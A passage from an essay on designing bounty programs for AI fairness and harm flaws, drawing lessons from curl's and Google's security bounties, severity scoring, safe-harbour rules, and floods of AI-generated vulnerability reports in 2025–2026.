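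An organiser can avoid arguing about causes by comparing the inputs each report covers. Each submitter would define a class of inputs, such as English requests for salary advice that mention the person's sex, and give a failure rate for it. A later report would be a duplicate if its prompts belong to that class and produce failures at about the same rate. The Spanish report falls outside the class, so it would count as new. Submitters would have a reason to claim very broad classes to block later reports, so the organiser should credit them only with the kinds of input they sampled.

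Duplicate reports can also be more useful in a flaw bounty than in a security one. The organiser usually learns little from a second report of the same security hole. But if six people run into the same failure with different prompts, ordinary users are probably running into it too. The organiser could set aside a fixed $500 per failure, pay $300 to the first submitter, and split $200 among others who independently report it within two weeks. Friends of the first submitter could try to claim the $200 by copying the report, so later reports should have to contain new evidence.

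### Why severity scores don't transfer

Programs that pay by severity need a way to grade it. The best-known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker would reach the system, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

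These questions miss most flaws. A hiring model can underrate women without an attacker, a data leak, altered records or an outage, so a scorer who answered the questions honestly would give that flaw a zero.

Some security teams reject CVSS even for vulnerabilities. The curl maintainers call it broken in their disclosure policy and say it often gives unsuitable results. They instead rate severity on four levels, from low to critical, and say that choosing among four is hard enough.

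In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, grading one as medium severity and 44 as low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and graded them all as low. They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. Both sides therefore agreed that 41 findings identified a real problem, but they gave the same grade to only four. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, after receiving many reports of problems that were unlikely ever to affect a user.

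Another disagreement took more than four months to settle. A reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot, which the ordinary internet naming system doesn't allow. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to list it as a vulnerability, so the reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on disputes in the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June, then agreed with the maintainers' decision.

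Everyone in that case agreed that the behaviour was wrong and argued only about whether it counted as a vulnerability. Such arguments are normal in flaw bounties, but formal disputes of this kind are still rare in security. This was the first since curl gained the right to assign its own CVE identifiers, and curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time. The CVE system also had an outside body to settle the dispute, which flaw bounties generally lack.

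Two of curl's practices would work well for AI flaw bounties. The maintainers often grade a new report by comparing it with recent ones, and their policy gives a past example for each severity level. They also publish a list of problems that don't count, such as small memory leaks and most crashes with no further effect. The organiser of a flaw bounty could publish similar examples of unfair or harmful behaviour. Examples near the boundaries between levels would help most, particularly if the program pays fixed amounts. At GitHub's public rates, moving a finding from medium to high adds $3,000 to the reward.

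### Permission to test

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* notes that bounty organisers commonly face questions about whether testing is legal. Security programs often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Elazari Bar On wanted the same protection for people who look for bias.

A safe harbour for people who look for AI flaws has to cover more than hacking. Testing a chatbot's safeguards requires sending requests that the developer's systems may treat as abuse, so the safe harbour should protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from legal action.

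It also can't cover everything. The submitter in the hiring example used 800 real applications, and the company can't waive the applicants' privacy rights or the employer's duties to them. Nor can a company authorise anyone to keep illegal images as evidence. The rules should therefore specify which evidence submitters must not collect and how they can report a problem without it.

### False reports and reports that arrive too fast

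Language models have made it very cheap to write a report. Since 2025 this has caused curl two different problems.

The first problem was false reports. curl opened its bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in vulnerabilities that language models had made up. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send them. Reports fell at first, but he wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that some made-up ones were still arriving.

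In March curl went back to accepting reports through HackerOne, without rewards. It then received far more reports, and they were much better. The table uses figures from *High-Quality Chaos* and *The pressure*, another of Stenberg's posts, with the number of reports in 2024 indexed to 100.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports | 100 | 200–250 | 400–500 |
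| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 15% | Under 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | About 15 | Under 13 | 60–80 |

Ending the rewards may not be why curl's reports improved. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. Rewards also don't explain why curl had received so many bad reports. In the year before curl closed its bounty, other open-source programs that paid, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw little or no increase in bad reports.

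The later flood of reports came without any payment. So R in the earlier arithmetic has to include whatever else submitters value, perhaps public credit for a vulnerability or practice with a new tool. When a report takes almost no effort, a small benefit is enough to make submitting it worthwhile.

By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg spent almost all his time verifying them, writing patches and drafting advisories. Anti-spam rules do little to reduce this work, because good machine-written reports would still be profitable with a $20 deposit. With a $500 reward, a deposit of about $87 would remove the profit, but a careful submitter with a disputed flaw would lose $52 on average. The curl team also doesn't want to discourage these reports, since about one in six is a real vulnerability.

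Its maintainers also reduced their work by accepting no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the team recovered and existing customers were unaffected. On 26 October they began asking people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. The team still handles serious problems privately because public reports give attackers slightly more time to exploit a weakness.

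On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the team confirmed it within hours. If the report had come during the July pause, it might have waited for weeks.

Google's main problem in 2026 was false reports. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google began in March to demand stronger proof from people reporting vulnerabilities in open-source software, because many AI-generated reports made up how to trigger a bug or described one with little effect on security. This evidently wasn't enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its own open-source products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

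Google's open-source bug bounty had paid between $100 and $31,337 per vulnerability, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). At the top rate, a report that costs $1 is worth filing if it has about a 0.003% chance of success. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, will process all the reports it had already received, and expects to give an update on a new format in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has also paused new submissions because of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

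Google's paid program received mostly invalid reports, while curl received mostly sound ones without paying. We would expect this result from the arithmetic, but the programs differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that money caused the difference.

Google and GitHub both now ask for a working demonstration of the problem. Stenberg says that producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report and now takes a prompt or two. A demonstration no longer shows that a person has worked hard, but it still shows that the software misbehaves. In a flaw bounty, the equivalent would be a script that sends a declared set of prompts to the model and counts the failures, and requiring one would stop most invented reports.

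It wouldn't stop accurate reports of differences the organiser doesn't consider unfair. A language model could compare thousands of groups on dozens of metrics and write up every gap it found, with correct figures and a working script for each. Anthropic's scan of curl was a mild version of this, since most of its findings were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. An organiser with a vague definition of unfairness would have to argue about each report separately.

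If the queue of reports grows too long, a flaw bounty may have to pause, as curl and Google did. But a security vulnerability harms nobody until an attacker finds it, whereas a biased hiring model rejects qualified people every day, whether or not anyone reports it. An organiser that pauses should at least keep accepting reports of serious harm that is already happening.
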